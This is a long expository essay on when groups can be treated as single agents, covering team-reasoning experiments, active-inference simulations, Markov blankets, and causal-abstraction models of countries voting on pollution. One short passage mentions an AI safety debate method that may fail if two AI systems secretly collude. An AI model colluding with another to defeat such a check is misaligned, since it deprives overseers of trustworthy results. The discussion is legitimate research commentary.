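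In a second experiment, 220 people each came to a laboratory with a friend and played with either that friend or a stranger. Friends felt much closer to their partners than strangers did, but made about as many team choices (10.0 out of 20, against 9.6). Closeness was correlated with team choices among strangers (0.25), but not significantly among friends. Thom and colleagues afterwards sorted the players by their patterns of choice, and 46.4 per cent of strangers appeared to follow a team strategy, compared with 20.6 per cent of friends. They suggest that friends used what they knew about each other to predict each other's choices.

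If that is right, people who know each other well may have less need to reason as a team, so an observer can't assume that closer groups are easier to describe as single agents. However, Thom and colleagues did this sorting only after the planned comparisons showed no difference, so the result needs a fresh test.

Other results are also mixed. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) ran two experiments. One strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. In *Focal Points Revisited*, Bardsley and Ule designed new games to test whether players use team reasoning or choose the best reply to a random partner. Their results were inconsistent with the best-reply explanation.

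More recent evidence comes from *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025). Players claimed discs laid out in front of them, in games where claiming every disc was the best choice whatever the other player did. Best-reply theories, including those that assume limited reasoning, therefore predict that people will claim them all. Between 35 and 63 per cent of players did so, depending on the game, and more than half did so in only four games. Most of the other claims were for shares that team reasoning predicts. Binmore could still answer that players who dislike being greedy were playing a different game from the one on the screen, because the payoffs shown left out that dislike.

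### A test that applies to any set of players

Team reasoning describes how people might think. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of agency, responded to Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* with a toy model that looks only at what they choose. An agent makes a decision d, the world is in some state x, and a known process G gives the probability of each outcome. Kosoy ascribes intent to the agent if there is some belief ζ and some utility function u for which its actual decision is the only one that maximises

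E[u(o)], with x drawn from ζ(d) and o drawn from G(d, x)

The belief ζ can depend on d, so an agent may think that the world will respond to its decision.

The same test applies to any set of players. The set's decision is the list of its members' decisions, and everyone else's decisions count as part of the world. Nina, Omar and the pair are then objects of the same type, and an observer can test all three on the same choice. Team reasoning, by contrast, uses either the individual level or the team level at any one time.

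In Kosoy's example, each player can choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Nina's toss passes the test if she wants the two results to match and has the following beliefs.

| Nina's decision | What she thinks Omar will do | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Choose tails | 0 |
| Tails | Choose heads | 0 |
| Toss a coin | Toss a coin | ½ |

Tossing the coin is better for Nina than choosing either face. The same is true for Omar if he wants the results to differ and thinks Nina would copy any face he chose. For tossing to be strictly best, a player must believe that the other's act depends on their own. If Nina thought Omar's act was fixed, tossing would give her the average of what heads and tails give, so it could never be better than both.

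The pair fails the test. When both toss, each of the four possible results has a probability of one quarter, so the pair's expected utility is the average of its utilities for the four. That average can't exceed the utility of the pair's favourite result, which it could get for certain by choosing those two faces. Tossing is therefore never the only best decision, whatever the pair wants, so the pair has no intent even though Nina and Omar each do. If both had chosen heads, the pair would have passed, because two heads might be what it wanted.

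The requirement of a single best decision also excludes constant utility functions, but it allows a utility function chosen to fit what the group did. Suppose Nina and Omar both defect in a prisoner's dilemma. If we assign the pair a utility of 1 for mutual defection and 0 for every other outcome, mutual defection is its only best decision. The pair then passes the test, although mutual defection is the standard example of two people failing to act as a group.

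The pair's decision passes the test if some goal fits it, whether or not that goal has any connection with what Nina and Omar want. Any combination of definite acts passes if no other decision could produce its outcome for certain. The coin example fails because the players randomise, and the calculation for the pair does not take their conflicting aims into account.

One could require the pair's utility to increase with its members' payoffs, as Bacharach did for teams. This would rule out mutual defection, since both players prefer mutual cooperation. But the requirement would also exclude groups that knowingly act against what all their members want, like the workers whose votes on the premises committed them to a safety guard that none of them wanted to buy. It would still allow the plan in which Nina cooperates and Omar defects, because U can favour Omar.

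Kosoy calls her model extremely simplistic and thinks a full theory would need a better account of single agents first. Part of the problem is that the model is applied to one decision at a time. Suppose an experimenter changes the game so that when only one player cooperates, both get 2. Cooperating is now better for each player whatever the other does. If Nina and Omar defected for their own payoffs, they will switch to cooperating, but a pair that wanted mutual defection will keep defecting.

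## A simulated group fitted as a single decision-maker

An observer with a long record of decisions can do more than apply Kosoy's test, which uses only one decision. Psychologists who study how people choose often estimate the parameters of a mathematical model of a decision-maker from a person's choices. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) did this with a simulated group. Because they had built the members themselves, they could compare the decision-maker they inferred from the group's behaviour with the decision-makers inside the group.

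### Preferences as expectations

The members follow active inference, the theory from neuroscience that Kulveit finds most promising. An agent in this theory has a generative model, which is a set of probabilities for how the world changes and how it produces what the agent observes. To perceive, the agent works back from an observation o to the state of the world that probably caused it. Bayes' rule gives the exact answer, but calculating it often takes too long. The agent therefore looks for an approximation q that makes the following quantity, the variational free energy, as small as possible:

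F = D(q, exact answer) − ln p(o)

D measures how far q is from the exact answer, and is zero when they match. The other part, −ln p(o), is called surprise and is large when the observation has a low probability under the model. A better approximation lowers D but cannot reduce surprise. To do that, the agent has to act so that its future observations fit its expectations.

Preferences are expectations of this kind. An agent that likes warmth has a fixed expectation of feeling warm, and it acts to make this come true. If C(o) is the probability it gives in advance to observing o, the value of an act is

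Value = Σ P(o given act) × ln C(o)

Suppose a gambler expects to win with probability 0.9. A machine that pays out 80 per cent of the time has a value of 0.8 × ln 0.9 + 0.2 × ln 0.1 = −0.54 for her, and one that pays out 20 per cent of the time has a value of −1.86, so she favours the first. This is the formula for expected utility, with ln C(o) as the utility of outcome o. Active inference also adds the information the agent expects to gain from an act to the act's value, so an agent with nothing left to learn ranks its options just as an expected-utility maximiser would.

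### The boundary of an agent

Active inference marks off an agent from its surroundings with a Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates inside from outside. Someone who knows the state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. The blanket's sensory states affect the inside but are not affected by it, and its active states affect the outside but are not affected by it. In a submarine, for example, the crew are inside, the sonar readings are sensory states, and the rudder and engine settings are active states. The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that any system that maintains such a boundary can be described as minimising free energy.

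These definitions don't limit the size of an agent. *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) explains why this appeals to people who study groups: in theory, an active inference agent can consist of smaller agents of the same kind and also be part of a larger one. A person and a firm would each have a generative model, preferences and a blanket, which would satisfy Kulveit's same-type requirement.

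According to Waade and colleagues, earlier simulations mostly described a group's members and how they interact. Researchers know the members' generative models because they write them, but they have to work out the group's model from what the group does.

### A hundred voters and three arms

The group's task is a multi-armed bandit. In each round it pulls one of three arms, which win with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. One part of the group senses the result and passes it on to the members. Each member then votes for an arm, and a voting part pulls each arm with a probability equal to that arm's share of the votes. Waade and colleagues ran the simulation with 4, 8, 16 and 100 members. The members already know the odds, so they have nothing to learn and only their preferences matter.

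The researchers then treated the whole group as one player and fitted the same kind of model they had given each member, using only the arms the group pulled and the results it received. They estimated one parameter, the action precision α, which determines how reliably an agent picks the option it considers best. At α = 0, the agent chooses at random.

Suppose a member at α = 1 votes for the best arm 98 per cent of the time and for each of the others 1 per cent of the time. At α = 0.5 it votes for the best arm 83 per cent of the time, and at α = 0.25 only 61 per cent. At α = 2 it does so 99.98 per cent of the time, which makes α = 2 hard to tell apart from α = 3. Waade and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tested their method on single agents. They could recover values up to 1, but above that the estimates clustered around 2 or 4 whatever the true value was, so they kept the members'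 α between 0 and 1.

When all the members had the same precision, the group had that precision too. Pulling an arm with probability proportional to its votes is the same as picking one member at random and pulling the arm it voted for, so a group of identical members behaves like one of them.

In a second experiment, the members differed in precision. The group's precision rose with their average precision, but less than proportionally. This is partly because the group averages the members' choices, which change little once precision is high. If half the members in the example have α = 0 and half have α = 1, the group pulls the best arm about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent if they all have the average, α = 0.5. Waade and colleagues also point out that they drew the members' precision from a skewed distribution, with more values below the average than above it.

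The third experiment changed the voting rule so that the group always pulled the arm with the most votes. The group's precision then rose much more steeply with its members' precision, and most steeply in large groups. A hundred members with α = 0.25 cast about 61 votes for the best arm and 19 for each of the others, so the best arm wins almost every time. The group soon became so consistent that the estimates of its precision clustered around 4, which reflects the researchers' prior assumptions about α more than the group's behaviour.

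In the fourth experiment, some members preferred winning and others preferred losing, to varying degrees, and the group's precision was much lower. The table gives the corresponding figures for the example, which has a hundred members.

| Members | Voting rule | Group pulls the best arm | Precision an observer infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All have α = 0.5 | in proportion to votes | 83% | 0.5 |
| Half have α = 0, half α = 1 | in proportion to votes | 66% | 0.29 |
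| All have α = 0.5 | most votes wins | almost always | too high to estimate |
| All have α = 1, but half want to lose | in proportion to votes | 49% | 0.14 |

### Why disagreement looks like noise

In the last row, every member knows what it wants and votes for it almost without error. The half that want to win vote for the first arm, and the half that want to lose split their votes between the other two. The group therefore pulls the first arm 49 per cent of the time and each of the others about 25 per cent. A single player who wanted to win but had a precision of 0.14 would pull the arms with the same probabilities, so no amount of data from this task could distinguish the player from the group.

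The fitted model assumes that the group wants to win and allows only the group's precision to vary, so any disagreement appears as imprecision. Letting the group's preferences vary as well would not solve the problem because, as Waade and colleagues note, an agent that doesn't mind whether it wins or loses (one with a constant utility function) chooses at random, just like one with a very low α.

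A different task could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose the arms win with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. An imprecise player who wants to win will pull the middle arm at least as often as the worst one. The divided group will mostly pull the best and worst arms, about 45 per cent of the time each, because hardly any member likes the middle arm best. Waade and colleagues recommend designing environments that distinguish between models, which is easier in a simulation than with a real firm.

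The estimate of α is not a reliable measure of how far a group acts as one agent. If a cult converted its dissenters, its precision would rise from 0.14 to 1, which fits Kulveit's idea that the group gains agency. But precision would also rise if the cult expelled them, or if it kept them and pulled whichever arm had the most votes. In the last case, the first arm would get about 49 votes and each of the others about 25, so the cult would look almost perfectly decisive even though half its members opposed what it did.

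### An exact match that is easy to lose

For a different kind of group, Heins, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *Spin glass systems as collective active inference*, derived the relation between the levels mathematically. Their group is a spin glass, a model from physics in which each of many units points up or down. Here each unit is an agent that sees which way its neighbours point and believes that a single hidden cause explains what they do. It works out how probable it is that this cause is "up" and then points up with that probability:

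P(up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(b + g × (neighbours up − neighbours down))))

The number g measures how much the agent trusts its neighbours, and b is its initial leaning. If g = 0.5, the agent has no initial leaning, and three neighbours point up while one points down, the agent points up with probability 0.88.

One can also describe the whole group without mentioning anyone's beliefs, by giving each arrangement of its members an energy. Each pair of neighbours lowers the energy by g if they agree and raises it by g if they disagree, and the leanings add a similar term. If members take turns to update, the group spends time in each arrangement in proportion to exp(−energy). With two members, g = 0.5 and no leanings, the energy is −0.5 when they agree and 0.5 when they disagree, so they agree 73 per cent of the time, the same figure that the rule for a single member gives.

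The group can then draw inferences. If someone fixes the positions of a few members as data, the others settle into each possible arrangement with the probability that Bayes' rule would give it. The members' trust and leanings become the parameters of the group's own statistical model, so they don't need to be estimated.

However, the match depends on conditions that real groups rarely meet. Suppose the two members update simultaneously instead of taking turns. Each copies the other's previous position with probability 0.73, so they often swap positions, and in the long run they agree only half the time. The energy that correctly predicted 73 per cent agreement when they took turns now gives the wrong answer, although neither member's beliefs have changed. Heins and colleagues found that the match also fails if one member trusts another more than it is trusted in return. It can also fail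 if members believe that each neighbour has its own hidden cause.

Even when the match is exact, the group is a different kind of agent from its members, because they infer and act while it only infers. Heins and colleagues regard this as evidence against the claim, common among supporters of the free energy principle, that complex systems consist of active inference agents at every level.

### A school that finds the dark

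A school of fish presents the reverse case, in which the group may infer something although its members don't. Golden shiners are small fish that prefer dim water. In a standard 2013 simulation of them, each fish swims faster in bright water and slower in dark water, stays near its neighbours, and turns to face the way they do. No fish estimates which direction leads to darker water, but the school finds and follows moving patches of shade.

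Heins (2026), in *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference*, asked what the school as a whole could be inferring. If the fish on the left are slower than those on the right, the water is probably darker on the left. The speeds of two fish indicate how darkness changes only along the line between them, so a third fish off that line is needed to estimate the change in the other direction. Heins wrote a statistical model that uses these differences in speed to estimate the gradient, which is the direction and steepness of the change in darkness. The model makes estimates for several overlapping patches of the school and combines them, giving more weight to the more certain ones.

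He simulated schools of 4 to 256 fish and compared the estimates with the true gradient. He measured accuracy by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. With 64 fish, the school's estimate scored 0.97, an error of about 14 degrees. With 256, it scored only 0.54, an error of about 57 degrees. Within single patches, the average score stayed between 0.76 and 0.96. The gradient can point in different directions across a large school, so one estimate for the whole school may be a poor summary.

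The estimates also became overconfident. Heins divided the squared error of each patch's estimate by the model's variance for that estimate. The ratio should average 1, but it rose above 1 at 32 fish and reached 2.98 at 128. At 256 fish it was between 1.6 and 2.3, depending on how quickly the darkness faded with distance. A simplified version of the model for a whole school of 64 fish had a much higher ratio, about 16, and its 95 per cent regions contained the true gradient only 47 per cent of the time. The overlapping patches count some fish twice, but the ratio was still about 10 when each fish was assigned to a single patch. Fish that swim close together also deviate from the model in similar ways, so the school provides fewer independent pieces of evidence than it has fish.

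The speeds carry the information. When Heins shuffled them among nearby fish, the score for a school of 64 fell from 0.97 to about 0.01. It is less clear that the school itself performs the inference, because anyone who measured the positions and speeds of the fish could calculate the gradient, just as one can calculate the wind from the angles of the trees. Heins accepts that a direct test would have to find a physical quantity in the school that acts as its belief and check that it changes as the model requires.

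Heins tested whether the estimates help to predict behaviour by combining the inferred gradient with the school's last direction to predict its next one. The predictions were more accurate than shuffled headings, most clearly in small schools. Comparing them with a prediction that the school keeps going the same way would show how much of this accuracy comes from the gradient. Across school sizes, the average accuracy of the predicted headings accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in how well schools found dark water. But Heins used the same simulations to choose the model's settings, and he recommends testing the model on new ones.

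### Whether the boundary is real

Waade and colleagues placed the Markov blanket by hand, deciding which part would sense, which would vote and which would pull the arm. Their simulation therefore can't help an observer find where a real group begins and ends. The observer could look for Markov blankets if they were physical features of the world.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a property of a statistical model, which shows which variables one can ignore when inferring another. Friston and others later used it to mark the boundary between an organism and its surroundings. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) call these Pearl blankets and Friston blankets, and argue that the success of Pearl blankets does not justify Friston blankets.

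One of the paper's examples is the knee-jerk reflex. Nerve cells in the spine make the leg kick, and either a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can set them off. If we know that the cells fired, learning that the hammer struck makes a command from the brain less likely. The hammer therefore belongs to the Markov blanket of the command, although nobody would call it part of the patient's boundary. The result also depends on how detailed the model is. If we add the tendon that the hammer stretches, the tendon takes the hammer's place in the blanket.

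In a commentary published with the article, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl object on mathematical grounds that having sensors and controls does not guarantee the kind of blanket the theory needs. Suppose the submarine's sonar detected an iceberg an hour ago and shows nothing now. The crew still remember the iceberg, so their beliefs are related to its position even when all the present readings and settings are known. Under mild assumptions, this relation disappears when the whole history of readings and settings is known, but the theory relies on a different condition.

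In reply, Ramstead (2021) argues in *The empire strikes back* that both kinds of blanket are one mathematical object in different settings, just as the number 1 is the same number in counting and in measuring. He also regards blankets as useful fictions, like other models in physics, which the theory does not have to treat as real. Scientists can then compare models of a boundary by how well they account for the data. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) add in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that describing a system as if it made inferences does not confuse the model with the thing, because the scientist's model describes something that behaves as if it had a model of its own.

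Bruineberg and colleagues answered that a Friston blanket isn't just a Pearl blanket, because it needs extra assumptions about which parts of a system influence which. They also noted that Friston says in his own commentary that the theory uses blankets to describe what exists.

Ramstead's answer is good enough for modellers who only want to predict a group, because they can draw a boundary wherever it helps. But they can't use a boundary drawn for convenience to determine which groups are agents. Another defence, *One person's modus ponens* (2022), argues that essentially all systems with enough variables have Markov blankets in the appropriate sense. If so, finding one around a firm is no more informative than finding that some utility function fits what the firm does. Bruineberg and colleagues mention that researchers have already described the Earth's climate and the governor of a steam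 engine as minimising free energy.

Comparing models by fit and simplicity, as in *Real Patterns*, would be more useful and could favour one boundary over another. But we would then be using that comparison to choose which groups to treat as agents, and the blanket would only mark the boundary we had chosen.

### Wanting something from the inside

The boundaries of human groups also shift. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that cells in a body have little choice about taking part, whereas people belong to several groups at once and can shirk their duties to pursue their own goals. They simulated two agents on a ring of 60 cells, where each agent had its own food source and both could use a third. The pair generally did better when the agents could infer each other's beliefs or align their goals. Such a model can represent members whose goals conflict with the group's, but this simulation includes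 no group with goals for its members.

The bandit group has no such goal either. Its only preference is about winning, and the results it passes on to its members give them no reason to change their votes. Adding a goal about the members is difficult because preferences in active inference are about observations, which come from outside through the sensory states. For a firm to prefer loyal employees, it needs an observation of their loyalty, such as a staff survey. But the employees are inside the firm and their answers determine the survey's results, while by definition the inside of an agent cannot affect its sensory states. The modeller would have to move the employees outside the boundary, and the remaining agent would be whoever reads the survey, much as "the firm" turned into its owner in the economists' models.

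Waade and colleagues suggest letting groups compete, keeping the successful ones, and seeing whether their members become more altruistic. Any such change would happen without the group intending it. This might describe a firm whose staff are loyal because firms with disloyal staff went bankrupt, but it would not describe West Point, where the Army changes its cadets on purpose.

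## Countries modelled as agents made of voters

In Waade and colleagues' simulation, the group played one game with fixed odds, and a divided group looked exactly like a careless player. An observer can often tell the two apart by changing the circumstances and seeing how the group responds. Jørgensen and colleagues use this idea to define a group as an agent if a simple model that treats it as a single rational decision-maker correctly predicts what happens when someone changes its surroundings or its members' preferences. Their main test involves five imaginary countries that vote on how much to pollute.

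### Agents that would have acted differently

The definition uses causal games, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues developed in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). A causal game is a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are decisions, some are payoffs, and the rest are chance variables. The game specifies probabilities for the chance variables, but a decision has none until the player chooses a rule for making it.

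*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a mouse on ice. It can go left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3.

Each variable also has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. The slipperiness of the ice is one mechanism, and the mouse's rule for choosing a direction is another. Mechanisms can affect each other. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse learns this, the mouse will start going left, so the diagram has an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese only once, after the mouse has formed its habits, the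 mouse still goes right.

Kenton and colleagues define agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat isn't one either, because it would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, since the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room.

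Jørgensen and colleagues define agency relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality. A decision-maker is an agent if it meets that standard in every context, where a context is a setting of all the other mechanisms. The usual standard is best response: maximising expected utility given how everything else behaves. The mouse is an agent if it always picks the direction more likely to lead it to the cheese, however slippery the ice is and wherever the cheese usually lies.

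The rock also meets this standard if we give it a constant utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if there are two contexts in which it responds differently to the same information. This condition excludes both the rock and Dennett's lectern.

This excludes things that never adapt, but it doesn't exclude constant utility functions. Suppose a wooden door swells over the years in a wet climate, so that it sticks even on dry days. The door behaves differently in wet and dry climates, and any behaviour is a best response under a constant utility function, so the door counts as a non-trivial agent. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that a further principle is needed to pick out the meaningful goals.

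Kenton and colleagues' method supplies such a principle by identifying responses that disappear when the decision no longer has any effects. The mouse would have no reason to respond to the cheese if its choice made no difference to where it ended up, whereas the door would swell even if nobody ever used it.

### When a simpler model is valid

Calling a group an agent also requires connecting a model of the group with a model of its members. Causal abstraction does this with two translations, one for outcomes and one for interventions. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes a test that starts with an intervention in the detailed lower model and calculates the result in two ways. The first is to calculate the consequences in the lower model and translate them upwards. The second is to translate the intervention upwards and calculate its consequences in the simpler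 upper model. The upper model is valid if the two results match for every intervention on an agreed list.

Their example is an election with 99 voters and two advertisements. The voters form three blocs of 33, and everyone in a bloc responds to the advertisements in the same way. An upper model can therefore replace the 99 votes with three totals and still predict the effect of running an advertisement. Making voter three vote yes has no clear equivalent in the upper model, so it can't be on the list of allowed interventions.

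Some groupings fail the test, such as total cholesterol. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) mentions an old dispute about whether a high-cholesterol diet was good or bad for the heart. Total cholesterol combines two kinds of lipoprotein with opposite effects on heart disease, so raising the total by 20 could increase or reduce the risk, depending on which kind rises. A model that contains only the total can't predict the effect.

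Jørgensen and colleagues extend abstraction to mechanisms, so that the models can also cover changes to how people respond or what they want. Both models must then predict the same equilibria after each change. They call an abstraction strong if every setting of a mechanism in the upper model corresponds to a change one could make in the lower model.

### A program made of an actor and a critic

The first application is a common kind of learning program with two parts, a critic that predicts how much reward each possible action will bring and an actor that chooses an action. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is higher the closer that prediction is to the actual reward.

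Suppose action A leads to a good state with probability 0.2, and action B does so with probability 0.7. The program gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. The expected reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for A and 0.66 for B. An accurate critic predicts these figures, so the actor chooses B. If a programmer swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 for A and 0.34 for B, and the actor switches to A.

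The actor and critic together always take the action that brings more reward, but neither maximises reward on its own. The actor would act the same after the swap if the critic's predictions didn't change, and the critic does equally well whether the reward it accurately predicts is low or high.

The upper model contains only an action, a state and a reward, with a single agent whose utility is the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that it is a strong abstraction of the model with two parts. Both models predict the same action, whatever probabilities the programmer sets for the states and rewards. This resolves a puzzle about the program's incentives. The program plainly tries to reach good states, but a standard method for reading incentives off a diagram with one agent had suggested that neither part had any incentive to influence the state. Kenton and colleagues had proposed the simpler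 diagram, in which the incentive appears, but hadn't justified using it.

The critic has no counterpart in the upper model, so the result doesn't cover tampering with the critic. If the programmer fixed the critic's predictions at 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the actor would choose A whatever the rewards were, and the upper model would often be wrong.

The proof also assumes that the critic is accurate about both actions, but the critic's utility does not require this. Suppose the critic correctly predicts 0.26 for A but wrongly predicts 0.1 for B. The actor chooses A, so the mistake about B does not lower the critic's utility. Neither part could do better by changing alone, but the pair gets 0.26 when it could have had 0.66. Two parts can therefore respond perfectly to each other and still fail to act as the single agent in the upper model.

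### Groups whose parts never adapt

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold. First, the upper model is a strong abstraction of the lower one. Second, the group's parts have independent mechanisms, which means that no part changes its rule of behaviour in response to the other mechanisms. Third, the upper model does not merge different states of the information on which the group acts.

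Suppose every traffic light in a town follows a fixed program, and someone models the lights as one agent that wants traffic to flow. We change a mechanism in the upper model, such as how drivers choose their routes. Because the abstraction is strong, some change in the lower model matches that change. The lights still follow their old programs, so they respond to any given traffic as they did before, and so does the group in the upper model. This is true of any two contexts, so the group never adapts.

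The condition about information prevents a mistaken inference. Suppose the lights stay green for 60 seconds when a bus is waiting and 20 seconds for a bicycle, but the upper model records only that something is waiting. If buses replace some of the bicycles, the lights will stay green longer on average, and someone using the upper model could think their programs had changed when they hadn't.

The simulated fish that found shade also followed fixed rules. If the upper model kept all the information the fish acted on, their school would not be a non-trivial agent, however well it found dark water. As with the thermostat, that could change if the modeller included the process that gave the fish their rules.

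Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like this could help make AI systems safer. In one proposed safety method, two AI systems debate a question, and the method may fail if they secretly work together. The proposition might apply to finished systems that no longer learn, but not to the systems together with the training that shaped them. It is also of little use for firms or courts, because people adapt, and the proposition doesn't establish that a group of adaptable members is an agent.

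### Five countries that vote on pollution

The pollution simulation draws on *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), which uses causal abstraction to replace a computationally demanding simulation of many individuals with a simpler model that responds to policies in roughly the same way. Jørgensen and colleagues add agents to the simpler model.

The lower model has 1,000 citizens in five countries, the smallest with 99 people and the largest with 412. If a citizen's country pollutes by an amount q and the world total is Q, her utility is

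U = aq − bq² − dQ²

Each citizen has her own values of a, b and d. The number a measures how much she gains from her country's pollution, b how quickly those gains tail off, and d how much she minds the world's total pollution. The interventions lower citizens' values of a, as a tax or a campaign might.

In the upper model, each country is a single agent with a utility function of the same form, whose numbers are A, B and D. When every country chooses its best level given what the others do, each one pollutes

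q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

The countries use one of three voting rules. To see how the rules differ, suppose a country has three citizens who differ only in a and would like pollution levels of 2, 3 and 7. We ignore the world total for now.

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utility functions and the country picks the level with the highest total utility, which here is the average, 4. Citizens also make or receive payments designed so that nobody gains by lying. Under median voting, the country picks the middle level, 3. Under random dictator, it draws one citizen at random and does what she wants, so the level is 2, 3 or 7. If a tax lowers the third citizen's preferred level from 7 to 4, Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting gives 3, median voting still gives 3, and random dictator gives 2, 3 or 4.

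With Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, a country is exactly the kind of agent the upper model describes. Adding up its citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form, in which A is the sum of their a's, B the sum of their b's and D the sum of their d's. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum with equal weights. Median voting gives no such formula. The country does what its median citizen wants, but a tax or a change in other countries' pollution can change which citizen is the median.

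The researchers therefore had to learn the translation from citizens to countries. For the first two rules, they estimated D/B by changing preferences only in the other countries and observing how each country's pollution varied with the world total. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 random interventions. The network took the change in every citizen's a and output a value of A/B for each country, which the formula turned into pollution levels. They tested these predictions on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted the levels that the countries would choose without intervention, averaged over many draws for random dictator.

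| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error of the model | Model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

The figures are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries. With average citizens in the formula, the world total before any intervention is about 8.3, so the error is below 1 per cent of the total for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, below 2 per cent for median voting, and about 60 per cent for random dictator. Since the upper model is exact for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, the error of 0.062 must come from the network's imperfect learning, and some of the error for median voting probably does too.

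The model fails under random dictator because the draw matters much more than the interventions. The ratio a/b can be more than three times as high for one citizen as for another, while an average intervention lowers a by only about a tenth. The network's input includes the interventions but not which citizen was drawn. In all five countries its predictions were slightly worse than the baseline, probably because it had learned chance patterns from the training data.

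After any draw, though, the country behaves as a perfectly rational agent with the dictator's utility function. A modeller who knew the winners could predict pollution exactly, but a model of the country would then be a model of one citizen, and List and Pettit wouldn't count such a group as an agent in its own right. A modeller could also treat the country as an agent that makes random mistakes, as Waade and colleagues did with their group. The definition allows this because the modeller can choose a looser standard of rationality than best response, so how well a country does as an agent depends partly on that choice.

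### How much a good fit proves

The errors for the first two rules are small, but the upper model is also very flexible. We can rearrange its formula to give

A/B = 2 × (q + (D/B) × Q)

Suppose D/B is 0.4 and the world total is 8. If the country's pollution is 1.5, its choice fits the model with A/B = 9.4. If its pollution is 3, its choice fits with A/B = 12.4. Any level of pollution fits some value of A/B, even a level chosen at random, so the evidence for treating countries as agents has to come from the network's success at predicting A/B from citizens' preferences in new cases.

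Beckers and Halpern warn that a freely chosen translation of interventions can hide important differences between models. In one of their examples, the first model has one variable that controls another, while the second has two independent variables. If we translate "set the first variable" as "set both variables to the same value", each model counts as a simplification of the other. They prevent this by letting the translation of outcomes determine the translation of interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues leave such restrictions to the modeller because they think the right ones depend on the context.

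Researchers who study how neural networks work face the same problem. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that sufficiently complex translations can match a network almost perfectly to an algorithm for a task that the network can't do. It suggests checking whether the translation works beyond the data it was learned from, as Jørgensen and colleagues did with their 500 new interventions.

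But the new interventions were of the same kind as the old ones, and the baseline ignored interventions. A network that predicted pollution directly from citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents, might have done equally well. A comparison with such a network would show how much the agents improve the predictions.

Another good test would be a change that was absent from the network's training data. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that models with agents could be used to answer questions such as how one country would react to another's new policy. The country with A/B = 9.4 and D/B = 0.4 pollutes by 1.5 while the others pollute by 6.5. If a neighbour signs a treaty and cuts its pollution by 1.4, and the remaining countries don't react, the formula predicts that this country will raise its own from 1.5 to 1.9. A network that had learned only a link between preferences and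 pollution would have no basis for predicting this.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that one can't measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure of it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. Someone who takes the intentional stance to make predictions can accept this, as long as she compares how well models with and without goals fit the system.

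The method also needs more information about members than its description suggests. Jørgensen and colleagues call their approach behavioural, or "black-box", because they judge a group by whether treating it as an agent predicts what it does. *Explaining Collective Agency* criticises the view that an interpreter may disregard a group's inner workings. In the simulation, the modeller can't disregard them, because the network needs data on how the preferences of all 1,000 citizens have changed.

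### When all the members agree

Members who want exactly the same thing do not always form a single agent. Jørgensen and colleagues show this with the game of Hi-Lo that Nina and Omar played. With best responses, the lower model has two equilibria, one where both players choose High and one where both choose Low. A single agent with the same utility function would always choose High for both. The models' predictions differ, so the pair is not a group agent.

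The answer changes if each player assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, which Jørgensen and colleagues call first-mover rationality. High then gives a payoff of 2 and Low gives 1, so both choose High. This makes the single-agent model a strong abstraction. So even members who agree completely may need a suitable way of reasoning, much as in theories of team reasoning.

The cult is easier to model because Ruth and Daniel don't need to coordinate. An evening of recruiting by either of them adds 8 to their shared utility, whatever the other does. Suppose the interventions on the list change only how much each kind of evening is worth. Each member then picks the more valuable kind, which also maximises the total, so the single-agent model is valid except when there are ties. The cult is therefore a non-trivial agent, and so is the mountain rescue team with the same payoffs. The method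 can't distinguish the two because it leaves out how the members came to want what they want. It also doesn't show that Ruth has lost anything. She is still a non-trivial agent because she would go home if evenings with her family became more valuable under her current utility function.

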